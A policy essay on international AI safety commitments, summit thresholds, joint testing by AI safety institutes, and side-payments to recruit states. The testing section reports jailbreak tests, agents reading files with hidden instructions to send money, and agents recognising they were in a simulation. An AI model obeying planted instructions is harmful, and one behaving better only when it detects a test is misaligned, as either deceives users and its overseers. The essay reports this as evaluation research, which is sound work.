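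Their most ambitious promise concerned step 5. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit. "Absent appropriate mitigations" means that the thresholds would describe what a model could do with its safeguards off. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called this the start of "Phase Two", in which countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe" (UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Computer Weekly reported that 27 nations would "set red lines", but noted in the same article that the statement lacked specificity.

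The promise had a deadline but covered only half of step 5, because the ministers didn't commit to any response if a model crossed a threshold. They also received the credit in May 2024, before they had done the work, and a pledge can most easily replace action when the credit comes first.

France hosted the next summit in February 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and attended the summit, describes it in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis to innovation and investment. Companies' safety frameworks and new security threats had been central to the earlier summits, but in Paris participants hastily organised side meetings in hotels around the city to discuss them.

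The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to develop them. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The attached list has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. This supports the lower of the two press counts. The list includes 21 of the 27 states that promised in Seoul to work on thresholds. The missing six are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

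The drift didn't even persuade the United States, whose signature mattered most, to sign. As Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts, The Times reported that Washington had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Of these, the published text leaves out only existential risk. Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

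The New Delhi declaration of 2026 set no thresholds either. The Seoul ministers had promised to set thresholds but not to respond when one was crossed. In their call 28 months after Seoul, Finland and Norway proposed that states meet in response, but they left the thresholds to be set later.

| Text | Loss of control | Furthest step reached or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Named as a risk | 1, with general encouragement to test |
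| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Broken down into behaviours | Promised the threshold in step 5, but no response |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Not mentioned | 1, for safety in general |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Central concern | Asked for steps 2 and 6, and a response without a threshold |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Named as a danger to test for | Promised steps 3 and 4 |

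With the Paris Call's common evaluation framework and standard report format, governments and companies have gone back to the steps that the Seoul ministers tried to skip. This work is less dramatic than setting red lines, but a threshold means little until everyone measures in the same way.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 against trying to steer the next summit back to safety, because a meeting that also covers inclusion, growth and present harms would produce watered-down results on every topic. He proposed a separate process for safety and security, led by technical experts and limited to the most advanced models. He thought the United States could accept this more easily, since it would not require broad regulation. The network of institutes is the closest thing to such a process.

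### What the institutes learned by testing together

The network had its first test results when it launched in November 2024. It also issued a joint statement on risk assessments and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its members have since run two larger testing exercises. In all three, they focused more on testing methods than on the models' scores.

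| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two agents for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Leaking sensitive information, fraud, hacking |
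| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Main lesson | Small differences in method change results | Safeguards are somewhat weaker outside English | Agents are harder to test than chatbots, and failed more often |

The first exercise shows why a threshold needs a joint protocol. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples each time. Singapore initially measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, compared with 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. If governments had set a threshold at 90 per cent, the model would have crossed it in Britain and the United States but not in Singapore. The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected figure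 was 96.2 per cent, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

In the reading test, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, largely because the American team had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. The institutes couldn't remove these differences simply by fixing bugs. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things because one team tried harder than the others to get the best out of the model. A commitment that includes a threshold therefore has to specify how much effort testers make, or developers who want to stay below the threshold will make very little.

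In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards in the other languages were mostly a little weaker, within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, was generally the weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Cantonese, models warned that a request was harmful but still gave part of the harmful instructions, which pass-or-fail scoring doesn't capture well.

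In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents on tasks with simulated tools, such as retrieving someone else's chat history or reading a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the better agent behaved safely in 46 per cent of cases on average, and the other in 23 per cent. The best results in the earlier chatbot tests had been around 99 per cent. The exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

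In the third exercise, some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which bears directly on tests for loss of control. This happened at least seven times in English, including one case in which an agent produced a false identity and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and its developer could then pass the model in good faith.

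The scoring was also unreliable. The institutes had two other AI models judge the agents' behaviour, and the models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, usually by being too lenient. With error rates that high, nobody could apply a threshold of 1 per cent without having people read the transcripts.

In the cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some of these failures may therefore reflect those faults more than the agents' abilities.

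The exercises were real cooperation, and smaller ones have followed. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether agents leak data during everyday office tasks (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026)). But the United States, which helped lead the first exercise, is not among the participants named in the second or third. Anonymity also makes the results less useful, because readers of the third report can't tell whose agent failed and no developer has to explain a failure.

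### What the institutes agree on

The United States hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026, the network published what they had agreed on, with a list of open questions. The agreement covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, does the scoring. NIST (2026) called it a "preliminary consensus" that reflected much of the American institute's existing work, and added that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

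Members have since tried to answer three of the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Singapore wrote about how to test a whole AI system as people use it, not just the model inside it. Canada considered how much evaluators should publish, and favoured openness except where details could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France asked what to test first when money and time are short, and suggested starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it.

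In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends always scoring different models by the same criteria, but allows evaluators to adapt their instructions to each model if they want to know the most it can do. It also recommends recording every adjustment and its effect, and checking automated scores against human judgement on a sample. Following this advice consistently would have prevented most of the confusion in the first exercise.

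The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), or how to interpret results. A test for loss of control would need nearly all of these. Two and a half years after Seoul, governments still have no joint protocol for the danger their ministers described there, although the network plans to take up agents next. This is what one would expect if AI advances faster than the timetable, and in the same year OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

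The institutes have nevertheless achieved more than the ministers. They reached some agreement on methods, where more staff and experience help. Work on thresholds stalled because of what developers would have to give up.

### A staged plan for binding limits

Some researchers want to take staging much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could lead to human extinction. Its researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, so they also propose four stages, with voluntary steps before binding limits.

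The final stage would go well beyond anything in the summit texts. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit others. The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
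| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

This is a plan for steps 5 and 6 that largely avoids step 4. Governments can count training operations, as they can tonnes of CFCs, so inspectors need not agree on how to test for loss of control. But the count is a weak indicator of danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set the limit low.

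The limit would also need regular revision. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer that stayed within the limit of 10²⁴ operations could train a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. That is twice the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, which is already above the limit. The draft lets the coalition change its thresholds. It also restricts research into better methods, but compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

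The main objection is that the later stages require governments to agree on the danger. A government can share test results or report incidents without believing that AI might cause human extinction. It is unlikely to ban the training of models that its companies already sell, and let foreign inspectors into their data centres, unless it believes something close to that. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They expect other countries to sign "once they understand AI risks better". But a government might study the risks closely and conclude that they are smaller than MIRI thinks.

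Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so a government could support it even if it isn't worried about superintelligence. This could widen the coalition somewhat. However, a government that mainly fears unemployment has less drastic remedies than giving up new models for decades.

The early stages could help settle the disagreement if governments used them to gather evidence that sceptics would accept. In the ozone case, DuPont gave up CFCs after scientists measured the damage. Governments that disagree about AI could record in advance which test results would change their minds, much as France's institute advises evaluators to do. They would first need a joint test for loss of control.

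## Side-payments: what recruits are offered

A government that doubts the danger of AI may still sign a safety commitment if it is offered something in return. A side-payment is a benefit that a lead actor gives a recruit for joining or complying, on top of any benefits from the commitment itself. It can be money, computing time, access to a model or help with testing.

A side-payment is a benefit that the lead actor offers a particular recruit on the condition that it joins. The lead actor can offer the next recruit less, or nothing, whereas a club benefit goes to every member. Aid has no such condition, as when Britain trains Kenyan evaluators whether or not Kenya signs anything. A bribe goes to the official who signs rather than to the country. Unlike a threat to withdraw something, a side-payment leaves a recruit that refuses no worse off than before.

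A benefit offered as a side-payment can later become part of a threat. Free computing time may persuade a government to sign, but once its hospitals depend on the computing time, the supplier can threaten to cut it off.

### The basic bargain

Suppose that complying with a testing commitment costs a recruit 6 and gives it safety benefits worth 2. It would lose 4 by complying, so it refuses. But if its compliance is worth 7 to the lead actor, any payment between 4 and 7 leaves both better off. With a payment of 5, the recruit gains 1 and the lead actor gains 2. Changing the payment changes how they divide the total gain of 3, but not the total itself.

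The recruit knows its own costs better than the lead actor does, so it has a reason to exaggerate them. If it claims compliance costs 8, the lead actor will believe it must pay at least 6, when slightly more than 4 would be enough. If it claims 10, the lead actor would have to pay at least 8 for something worth 7, and the deal falls through.

A suspicious lead actor can offer less, but then it loses the recruits whose costs really are high. Suppose half the candidates have costs of 6 and half have costs of 8, and the lead actor can't tell them apart. If it offers 6, all of them join and it gains 1 from each. If it offers 4, only the half with lower costs join, but it gains 3 from each of them, an average of 1.5 per candidate. The lead actor does better with the lower offer, even though a deal with the others would have left both sides better off.

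Paying in advance creates another problem. A recruit that already has its 5 can save a net cost of 4 by no longer complying, and no court will make it return the money. Instalments reduce this risk. In a bargain divided into five equal stages, each stage costs the recruit 1.2 and brings it 0.4, and the lead actor pays it 1 afterwards. The recruit gains 0.2 per stage and gives up all later payments if it stops. Instalments also reduce the recruit's own risk, because if the lead actor fails to pay, the recruit has lost 0.8 instead of 4.

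Paying in instalments works better without a fixed end, because the lead actor has little reason to make the last payment if nothing comes after it. The lead actor also has to be able to see whether the recruit complied, or it could keep paying one that doesn't.

### Payments need members who are committed to staying

In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco asked whether the members of a coalition could use their gains to pay outsiders to join. In the ten-state game, the stable coalition has four members that get 2 each, while every outsider gets 12. A fifth state would get only 5 by joining, so it would need 7 more to match what it gets outside. The four can afford this because the fifth state's compliance brings each of them 3, or 12 in total. They pay 1.75 each and end up with 3.25 instead of 2.

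But now each of the four has a reason to leave. A member that left would get 12, because the other three and the new recruit would keep complying even without the payment. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that payments can enlarge a coalition only if some members are already committed to staying in it.

Four committed members can pay all six outsiders to join, because each recruit costs them 7 and brings them a combined 12. Each of the four then gets 9.5, compared with 2 in the coalition of four, while the six that waited for a payment get 27 each. Every state would therefore rather be paid to join than be one of the committed members, so if a lead actor announces generous payments early, fewer states may be willing to join without one.

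Governments probably come closest to committing themselves when they put a promise into domestic law. The EU's AI Act requires safety frameworks from developers, so the European Union can't easily drop that requirement, whereas a government that has only signed a declaration can abandon it within a day.

### How the ozone regime paid and punished

In early 1990, neither China nor India had joined the Montreal Protocol. Together they had more than a third of the world's people, and millions of their households were likely to buy refrigerators, which then used ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol already gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals an extra ten years to comply, but the two governments also wanted money and technology.

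In London that June, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and the fund pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. If a factory has to spend $3 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, its incremental cost is $2 million. The parties set aside $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

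The fund's design addresses both problems in the basic bargain. It pays project by project, so a country that stops complying risks losing money for later projects. A committee reviews each project's expected cost, which makes costs harder to exaggerate. The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones, and a vote needs a majority in each group to pass, so donors can't cut off a recipient by themselves.

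The protocol also punished states that stayed out. From 1990 its parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. They also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. However, the parties could exempt a non-party that showed it was keeping to the limits.

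China and India faced the payment and the trade restrictions at the same time, so their decisions don't show how much each measure contributed. Side-payments cost existing members more as a coalition grows, because members pay when a state joins. Trade restrictions cost them less, because they lose trade only with the states that stay out.

The ozone fund would be hard to copy for the most demanding AI commitments. A refrigerator factory can show an invoice for its new equipment, but when a developer holds back a model for six months, the cost is lost revenue, which only the developer can estimate. A fund for AI could reasonably pay for testing institutes, staff and secure computers, but if it compensated recruits for delays, they could claim almost any amount.

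### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Several researchers want to offer recruits access to AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which used the American lead in nuclear technology to promise help with its peaceful uses while limiting the danger. *Chips for Peace* proposes an alliance whose members would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members. Members would share the benefits of AI, partly to compensate each other for the burden of regulation.

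The nuclear precedent also shows a risk of offering side-payments. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. By then neither country could take back what it had supplied.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with this by defining benefit-sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The second and third can conflict, because the skills that let a country build its own medical models also help it build other models.

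Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They divide the options into the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits, and suggest that governments could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement.

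Money is the simplest payment. Recruits can spend it on whatever they need most, so they may value cash more than chips that cost the same. But they have reason to doubt large promises of money. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

An offer gives a recruit no reason to join if the recruit would get the same thing anyway. Anyone can download fairly capable models, and the price of using the best ones has been falling. A lead actor therefore has to offer something scarce, which in AI tends to be what governments and companies least want to give away.

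### What an AI coalition can offer

**Chips and computing time.** A recruit can use computing power to train models, adapt existing ones or run public services. A government can give the recruit chips to keep, or pay for time on a cloud company's machines. Cloud time suits payment by instalments because the company can increase, reduce or end it. The company can also check whether any customer is training a high-risk model.

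Chips are harder to take back, but the supplier's government can still restrict their use. Under an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an advanced chip already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the centre starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). The threshold is roughly the combined performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. But a government that ignored such a rule would still have the chips in its territory.

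American think tanks have recommended using computing power to win over partners. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2025 for using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. A Gulf state could comply with these safeguards without testing any models for safety.

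**Access to models.** Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefit-sharing and the diffusion of power among the advantages of doing so. But published weights can't serve as a side-payment, because non-members get them too and nobody can withdraw them.

A developer can instead run the model on its own servers and let the recruit use it from there. *Structured access* (2022) describes this arrangement, in which users have no copy of the software to modify. The developer's safeguards stay in place, and the developer can end access at any time. Its government can also end access, as the US government did in September 2026 when it cut off Britain's early access to new American models.

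Subsidising access can be cheap for a lead actor. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, at least 20 per cent of average annual income in low-income countries. A lead actor could have bought 100,000 subscriptions for $24 million a year. That is about three times what the US export credit agency authorised for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. However, subscriptions help only people with a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world lacks.

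**Help with evaluation.** Testing institutes can train a recruit's staff and share their test questions, software and findings. This help both rewards compliance and lowers its cost. Suppose an institute has already built its tests, and sharing them costs 1 and saves the recruit 3. The recruit's cost of complying falls from 6 to 3, and it needs an additional payment of only 1. The lead actor spends 2 in total, compared with at least 4 if it paid only in cash.

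The institute can stop sending new tests, but it can't take back what it has taught. The main danger of sharing is that detailed findings could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) therefore sorts information into three groups: "No Brainers" that the British and American institutes should share, a "Gray Area", and "High Trust" information that they would probably not gain from sharing. It also warns that AI companies may stop trusting an institute that passes on what they have told it.

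**Help with security.** A lead actor could help recruits protect their data centres, find flaws in their software or detect outbreaks of disease. The lead actor would benefit too, since cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the United States sharing data on objects in orbit, even with China, to prevent satellites from colliding. Some security tools can also help attackers, who can exploit the software flaws that a model finds. A threat to withdraw security help is also not very believable, since carrying it out would make the lead actor less safe.

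**A seat in decisions.** Recruits may want a say in which dangers the coalition tests for, which languages it tests in, and who gets its money. Many governments have had little say in AI so far. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A seat costs no money, but a recruit that can veto changes may use its veto to keep the terms weak. It would be safer to give new members votes on spending and test languages while the founders keep control of the main commitment, at least at first.

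| Offer | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Lead government or its companies | Hardly, after delivery | Yes, if the recruit can train large models |
| Cloud computing | Lead government or cloud companies | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, though the provider can monitor use |
| Models on the developer's servers | Developer, or a government that subsidises it | Yes, immediately | Less, while the safeguards hold |
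| Published weights | Developer | No | Yes, to members and non-members |
| Evaluation help | Testing institutes | Future help only | Little, apart from sensitive findings |
| Security help | Lead government | Yes, but it also harms itself | Some tools help attackers |
| A seat in decisions | Existing members, who give up some control | With difficulty | No |

Evaluation help is the best offer for most recruits because it is cheap, fairly safe and directly helps them keep the commitment. It won't persuade a country that hosts a frontier developer to accept long delays. To persuade such a country, a lead actor would have to offer something worth far more, probably chips or access to the strongest models.

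Such large offers can make the danger worse. Dennis and colleagues mention research suggesting that shared technology can encourage a state that is behind to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided, because it has a better chance of winning. Similarly, paying states to give up their frontier projects may lead other states to start projects in order to be paid to stop them.

### Pax Silica offers a club without safety terms

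Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, offers something close to what O'Keefe proposed, but without the safety commitments. According to VOA, the State Department said when the initiative began in December 2025 that it would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. Members cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI, and many governments want to join.

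Pax Silica has asked members for some things in return. When India joined in February 2026, it and the United States also committed to regulation that promotes innovation, which the announcement contrasted with "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes" elsewhere (reproduced in News India Times, *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration*, 2026). Strict regulation at home evidently does not prevent a government from joining, since the European Union joined in June along with the Netherlands, Germany and Greece (Financial Times report relayed in Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026).

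The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers sensitive technology and infrastructure such as ports and power supplies. It adds no safety terms, such as requirements to test models, report incidents or hold back releases.

A working group on "security and resilience" comes closest to safety. Members could use it to agree on how to protect model weights from theft, which companies also promised to do in the 2023 White House commitments. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the five proposed groups could deliver within six months. Governments that want safety terms could raise them there. Six of the ten signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the network of testing institutes,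 so they already have people who could write a testing requirement.

Membership has also turned out to be a weak guarantee of access to chips. On the day Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed the declaration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule on advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Companies based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" designers of advanced chips, so those without a separate approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

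The rule mainly targeted China and required licences rather than imposing a ban, but joining did not exempt the three governments. Other governments will probably remember this if Washington ever offers them chips in return for safety commitments.

Adding safety terms now would be awkward. The United States could have offered a side-payment in return for testing before India joined, but asking for testing today would mean threatening to withdraw something India already has.

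### The objection that conditional access is coercive

A poor country that needs computing power may have no real choice about the conditions attached to it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit-sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China, because both can use it to win allies. They point to global health, where developing countries share genetic samples but usually do not get the resulting products, such as those for fighting pandemics.

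Dennis and colleagues describe two ways offers can become coercive. In one, a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to lift the restriction in return for an agreement. Suppose a country buys chips worth 5 to it. The lead actor blocks the sale, then offers to allow it if the country accepts the testing commitment from the basic bargain, which costs 6 and brings 2. The country agrees because it gets 1 (5 + 2 − 6) instead of 0, even though it had 5 before the lead actor intervened.

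The other way takes longer. A country accepts access to a foreign model and builds its public services around it. The supplier later threatens to end that access unless the country changes an unrelated policy.

A true side-payment leaves the recruit free to refuse and be no worse off, as a defender of conditional access can reply. But this doesn't address the case where the lead actor made the recruit worse off before offering anything, or the case where the danger comes after the recruit has accepted.

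A better answer is for the coalition to limit when the lead actor can suspend benefits. The agreement could allow suspension only for listed breaches of the safety commitment itself, and require several months' notice so that a hospital, for instance, has time to change suppliers. A committee with equal numbers of suppliers and recipients could decide whether a breach has occurred, much as the ozone fund's committee makes funding decisions. Large recruits can also bargain for such terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market.

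These limits on withdrawing benefits protect recruits from pressure, but they also weaken the lead actor's protection against cheating. If the lead actor must give six months' notice, a cheating recruit gets six more months of computing time. A lead actor should probably accept this, because recruits that fear a sudden cut-off will look for alternatives. On 3 December 2026, when eight European companies pledged to work together on AI projects, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). If more countries respond in this way, the lead actor will have less to offer and there may be more frontier developers to restrain.

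### The objection that payments attract the insincere

A government that signs a commitment to get AI chips may not care about safety. It will do the minimum needed to keep receiving chips, and it may ask for weaker terms once it is a member. A state that would have signed for nothing may also hold out for payment when it sees a neighbour being paid.

For many commitments, sincerity doesn't matter much. If a developer tests its models properly because its government wants computing time, those models are as well tested as anyone else's. Similarly, factories that gave up CFCs for money helped the ozone layer as much as factories that gave them up for other reasons.

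Insincerity matters when the lead actor can't see what a recruit is doing. A government that believes in the danger will probably keep looking for signs of it when nobody is checking, but one that signed to get chips will not. Payments are therefore better suited to visible acts, such as publishing a test report or opening an institute, than to promises about secret research.

The form of the payment can also help separate sincere recruits from insincere ones. Suppose any government that signs loses 2 units of benefit because of criticism at home. A cash payment worth 5 units would attract both kinds of government. If the lead actor instead offers equipment and training for a testing institute, the offer might be worth 5 units to a government that intends to test models but only 1 to a government that doesn't. The insincere government would lose 1 unit overall by signing, so it would stay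 away.

This works less well with chips, which are valuable to almost everyone. A lead actor that has to offer them can hand over small amounts as the recruit completes each step, and hold back large transfers until the recruit has kept its word for some time. Until then, it should also keep the recruit out of decisions about the coalition's terms. The ozone parties could let recipients share control of the fund because everyone could count the tonnes of CFCs. The largest payments for AI commitments should wait until inspectors can check those commitments about as reliably.

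## Keeping members whose domestic costs differ

A government that joins a coalition may later find it too expensive to stay, and side-payments rarely cover the whole cost. How much a country loses by complying depends largely on its role in the AI industry. If developers had to hold back new models for six months, a state with a frontier developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead, while a state that only uses AI would wait a little longer for better software.

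| Part in the industry | Example | Costs it most | Costs it little | Pressure at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts frontier developers | United States | Delays to training or release | Shared test methods | The government has promised to protect the American lead |
| Supplies chips or the machines that make them | Netherlands | Limits on sales | Tests of finished models | Keeping the machine maker ASML from growing abroad |
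| Wants its own developers | France | Rules that only large companies can afford | Incident reports | A €109 billion private investment plan |
| Mainly uses AI | India | Limits on access to models and chips | Tests that foreign developers pay for | A promise that 1.4 billion people will not be left behind |

The American pressure was clear at the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice-President J.D. Vance said his government would not "snuff out the start-ups and the grad students" working on AI, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025). The French and Indian entries come from the same summit, where Macron announced the investment plan and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of the risk to his citizens, The Brussels Times reports. In the Dutch case, ASML talked in early 2024 of expanding abroad, and the government promised €2.5 billion for housing,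 transport and training around the company's headquarters.

The table shows why the same terms can burden one member very little and another heavily, although real countries don't fit into just one row. India also wants its own developers, and the United States designs most of the advanced chips that its developers use.

### What supporters at home will accept

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level and with their own parliaments, ministries, companies and voters at the other. A leader who pleases foreign colleagues but not these domestic groups may lose office, so an agreement lasts only if it is acceptable at both levels.

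Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any decision at home that is needed to approve or carry out an agreement, not only a vote in parliament. If a government promises its lenders austerity and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. A government's win-set is the set of agreements that could win approval at home.

Suppose one government's supporters will accept at most six weeks of testing before a model's release, and another government's supporters insist on at least four. Any rule between four and six weeks can win approval in both countries. If the first government's supporters would accept at most three weeks, the win-sets (the rules each government's supporters would accept) would not overlap, and agreement would be impossible. If they would accept up to four and a half weeks, agreement would still be possible, on terms close to what that government wants. A small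 win-set thus makes failure more likely but helps a government bargain. American negotiators used this in the Panama Canal talks when they warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise to free-ride on others' efforts, from involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. Outsiders often can't tell which they are seeing, and a government that has changed its mind may blame its parliament.

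Voluntary commitments carry a particular risk of involuntary defection, in which a government breaks a commitment because it lacks domestic support. A head of government can sign without formal ratification, but this only postpones ratification in Putnam's broader sense, the domestic approval needed to carry out the commitment, until somebody has to pay for a testing institute or order a company to wait. The government then learns what its supporters will accept only after signing. A lead actor could reduce the risk by asking each recruit beforehand which ministry would carry out the commitment and under what law.

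Domestic politics can also help governments keep their promises. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 per cent of national income, Japan agreed to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter agreed to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments did nearly all of what they had agreed. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy and used the foreign demand to win the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant to the end.

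A lead actor in AI can look for such minorities, for example in testing institutes or among company employees who have called for a slower pace. But foreign pressure helped in Bonn because Schmidt was willing to give in to it. A government that has campaigned against foreign control of AI may gain more at home by visibly resisting such pressure than by giving in.

### One rule or separate levels

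Suppose a coalition has three members whose supporters tolerate different levels of stringency, whatever the other members do. Supporters tolerate up to 10 in country A, 6 in country B and 2 in country C. A country outside the coalition does nothing.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| One rule, without C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Separate levels | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |

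If every member must follow a single rule, C holds the others back, and the coalition doubles its total by dropping C. This is the argument for starting with a small core. If members commit to separate levels, the coalition has no reason to drop anyone, because C's 2 adds to what A and B do.

The totals give every member's units of stringency equal weight. If C hosts the frontier developers and each of its units is worth ten of any other member's, dropping C yields 12, less than the 24 from the weak common rule, while separate levels yield 36.

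In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) proves a general version of this result. Downs and colleagues had argued that broader membership leads to shallower terms. Gilligan shows that this follows from their assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. He asks why two states that care about a polluted lake should pollute more because a third has joined them, when the third wants to keep its own pollution high and gains nothing from theirs.

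In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each invited state. In his numerical example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the reluctant fifth would emit 2.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
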